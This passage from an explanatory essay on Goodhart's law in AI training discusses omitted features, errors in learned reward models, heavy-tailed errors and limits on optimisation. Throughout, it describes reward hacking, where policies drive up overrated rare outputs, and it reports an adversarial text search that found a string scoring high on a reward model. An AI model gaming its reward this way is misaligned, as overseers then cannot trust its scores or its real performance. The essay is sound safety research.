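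Neth offers two conditions instead. Minimal Balance requires at least one omitted feature to be above its minimum wherever true value is highest. If it holds, maximising the proxy never gives the best result. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current state. If it holds, fully maximising the proxy is worse than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3).

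Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the earlier theorem already shows that optimisation drives the omitted feature to its minimum. But it suggests a useful test of a proxy, which is whether any amount of what the proxy counts could make up for losing the omitted feature altogether. The medical rubrics fail this test, because no number of extra points makes up for advice so long that a worried parent misses the instruction to seek care.

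A reader's comment on the online article *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* goes too far in saying that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no room for efficiency gains, such as sleeping in a bed instead of on the floor. The world may start with unused resources, as it does at (2, 2). But the model's limit on resources is fixed. If an invention raised it from 20 to 70, maximising x alone would reach 6.1, slightly better than (3, 3), though y would still be 0.

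A learned criterion can help a great deal with omissions, even if it gets the details wrong. Suppose a reward model counts both features but scores them as 1.2x + 0.8y. The state it scores highest has 3.58 of x and 3 of y. The total is 6.58, which is 0.06 below the best possible. Leaving y out lowers the total by 2.4. This supports Grace's distinction between a face with no nose and a face with a slightly wrong one, at least where each feature gets harder to increase the further it is pushed.

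### How complicated a line the score can draw

Slightly wrong weights are a mild error, and a neural network can make many others. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) divide a trained network's shortfall into three parts. Approximation error arises because a network of limited size may be unable to represent the ideal rule. Estimation error arises because the data are a finite sample, and optimisation error because training stops before it finds the best network. None can be negative, so they cannot cancel out. A simple measure has a large approximation error. A flexible network reduces this error, but far more rules then fit the same data, and which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias.

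*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any fixed average error above zero, however small, there are realistic sets of data on which a reward model can have that error and still lead to a policy whose true reward falls far short of the best possible. This can happen when bad behaviour is rare in the data, like the sensor hack in Jenner and Treutlein's example.

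The guarantee holds again when the data cover every possible output and the error is small enough for that coverage. In the simplest case, every output has a probability of at least p in the data, and the average error is at most ε. The reward model then misjudges no output by more than ε/p, so its highest-scoring output is at most 2ε/p worse than the best one. If a question has 100 answers, all equally common in the data, an average error of 0.0001 limits the loss to 0.02. So if the data are fixed and cover every output, developers can make the reward model safe to maximise by reducing its error far enough.

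This requirement on the average error is unrealistic for text. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, put the number of possible token sequences at more than 10^2000. At least one sequence must then have a probability below 10^−2000, and the average error would have to be even smaller than that probability.

Fluri and colleagues' result concerns the worst case, so it shows what failures can happen when the error is low, not what usually happens. Tien and colleagues' robots show that such failures do sometimes occur. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* recommends testing the finished reward model more directly by training a new policy on it from scratch. In its experiments, the severity of the failures could depend heavily on the reward model's design and on the mix of recorded behaviour.

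### How many outputs an optimiser can search

Errors on rare outputs matter because training draws a policy towards outputs whose scores are too high, including rare ones. The optimiser's curse makes this happen even if the errors average out to zero.

The same problem appears in image classifiers as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often invisibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained them partly by the number of inputs. Suppose a score multiplies each input by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. Raising the inputs with positive weights by 0.01 and lowering those with negative weights by 0.01 adds 0.001 to the score per input. The score rises by 0.01 with 10 inputs and by 10 with 10,000 pixels, though no pixel changes noticeably. An optimiser can therefore change a criterion that depends on many inputs by combining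 many small changes. Training a policy to maximise such a criterion is like attacking a classifier, even though nobody intends an attack.

Kwa and colleagues searched for text that would score highly on Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model with 7 billion parameters. They used a faster version of a method for finding strings of text that defeat chatbots' safety training. After 1,000 rounds, the best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. But the original language model would produce that sequence with a probability of about e^−1340. A policy that gave it one time in 100 would diverge from the original model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points, far less than it could gain by shifting the same distance towards ordinary high-scoring answers. Someone with a copy of a reward model may therefore find an error that a policy starting from fluent text would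 hardly ever reach.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can make a measure diverge from a goal. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the feeding robot's spoon went past the mouth. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a sign without changing what it indicates, as in painting a strawberry red. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, such as a grower who plants redder apples because buyers pay for colour.

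The regressional kind is the easiest to analyse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the score as the true value plus an error, and optimisation as keeping only the outputs that score above a rising threshold. When the error is independent of the value, the result depends on the error's tail, which is how quickly errors become rare as they get larger.

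In the following example, true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The normal and exponential errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The power-law error is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.1/x)³, which gives a standard deviation of 0.09. The table shows the average true value of the outputs kept.

| Outputs kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
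|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best 1 in 20 by score | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Best 1 in 2,700 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Best 1 in 90,000 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Best 1 in 1.2 million | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Stricter selection keeps helping with the normal error, which is light-tailed. With the exponential error it stops helping, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a weak Goodhart's law. With the power-law error, which is heavy-tailed, it destroys nearly all the earlier gain, which they call a strong Goodhart's law. For a threshold t of 1.1 or more, the average in the last column is exactly t / (2t − 1), which falls towards 0.5, the average without selection, as t rises.

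An output worth 1 needs an error of at least 4 to reach a score of 5, and a worthless output needs an error of at least 5. Under the power law, the larger error is about half as likely as the smaller one, so being valuable only about doubles an output's chance of reaching that score. Under the normal distribution, the larger error is about e^450 times less likely, so almost every output that reaches that score is valuable.

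A test on ordinary outputs would favour the worse score, the one with the power-law error. Before any selection, its correlation with true value is 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the score with the normal error. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping a fraction of at least about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is that correlation. By this rule, safely keeping only the best 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is cautious, since in the example it would stop at the best 30 percent, which have an average value of 0.84, although the best 5 percent average 0.92.

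A KL penalty also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose an answer with a probability of one in a million has a score 1,000 points too high. A policy that gives this answer one time in 100 instead has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the original, but its average reward is about 10 points higher. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy. They call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", which here means that the policy is no better than the original, not that it is much worse. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

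Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences from a chatbot were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. That makes the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors depend on an answer's true value, so that some features that raise the proxy score also make answers worse.

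*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that selecting for a high score never does worse than choosing at random if errors are independent of value, but can if they are dependent, even with light tails. Suppose value and error are both normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, so that worse outputs tend to be more overrated. Each extra point of score then changes the expected value by (1 − 1.5) / (1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25 points. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that in the normal case true value keeps rising as long as it varies more than the error does.

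They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur with low true values. Optimisation then drives true value towards its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but extreme errors are most common among the worst outputs, so true value falls without limit. Some dependence between error and true value seems likely in practice. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of complicated plans, which can do more good or harm than simple ones and are also harder to evaluate.

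### What limits on optimisation can repair

Replacing a simple measure with a learned criterion therefore removes many omissions but adds errors that are hard for people to spot and easy to find through optimisation. A reader can guess from the objective "maximise advertising revenue" that community well-being will suffer, but no one can inspect a reward model's weights to find the one answer in a million that it badly overrates.

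Limiting optimisation does help with those errors. If a reward model's average error on the original policy's answers is ε, its average error on answers chosen by best-of-n selection is at most nε, because selection makes no answer more than n times as likely. This holds whatever the tails and however the errors depend on value. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average error of 0.01 can become at most 0.04 with the best of 4, but with the best of 100 the bound is 1, which is already the largest possible error. A limit in nats gives no such bound, since the overrated answer in the earlier example became 10,000 times as likely at only 0.08 nats.

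Developers can also cap the reward, which removes its heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce a new error. Profits from trading shares, for example, really are heavy-tailed, and a capped reward would penalise a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose holding the features that the proxy omits fixed while the robot works. In Neth's example, a robot that starts at (3, 3) and cannot change y stops at 6.58. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose updating the proxy at regular intervals so that it covers the features that currently give people the most value for the resources used. The two ideas can be combined in a proxy that makes the robot trade the least worthwhile feature for the most worthwhile one and leave the rest alone, and the robot then eventually reaches the best state. Neth replies that these methods require people to measure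 everything they value, and that people use proxies because they can't do this.

Neth makes a less demanding suggestion, that people maximise the best proxy they have, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better one. In the example, they would stop at 6.58 without knowing the formula for true value. But they would have to notice the decline in time and attribute it to the right cause. Nobody would have stopped in time in the case of the two drugs that cause harm together after twenty years.

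Maier and colleagues argue that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The results on rare outputs and heavy tails support that premise, since tests on ordinary data can miss both. Maier and colleagues also consider the strong form of Goodhart's law the plausible default, but the evidence for that is weaker. The theorems cover only particular distributions, and Kwa and colleagues mostly found light tails, though in only two reward models.

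A limit on optimisation also does not correct an error that most graders share. A reward model that has learned to score a well-spelled answer with the wrong dose above a misspelled answer with the right one will make that mistake even when choosing between only two answers.
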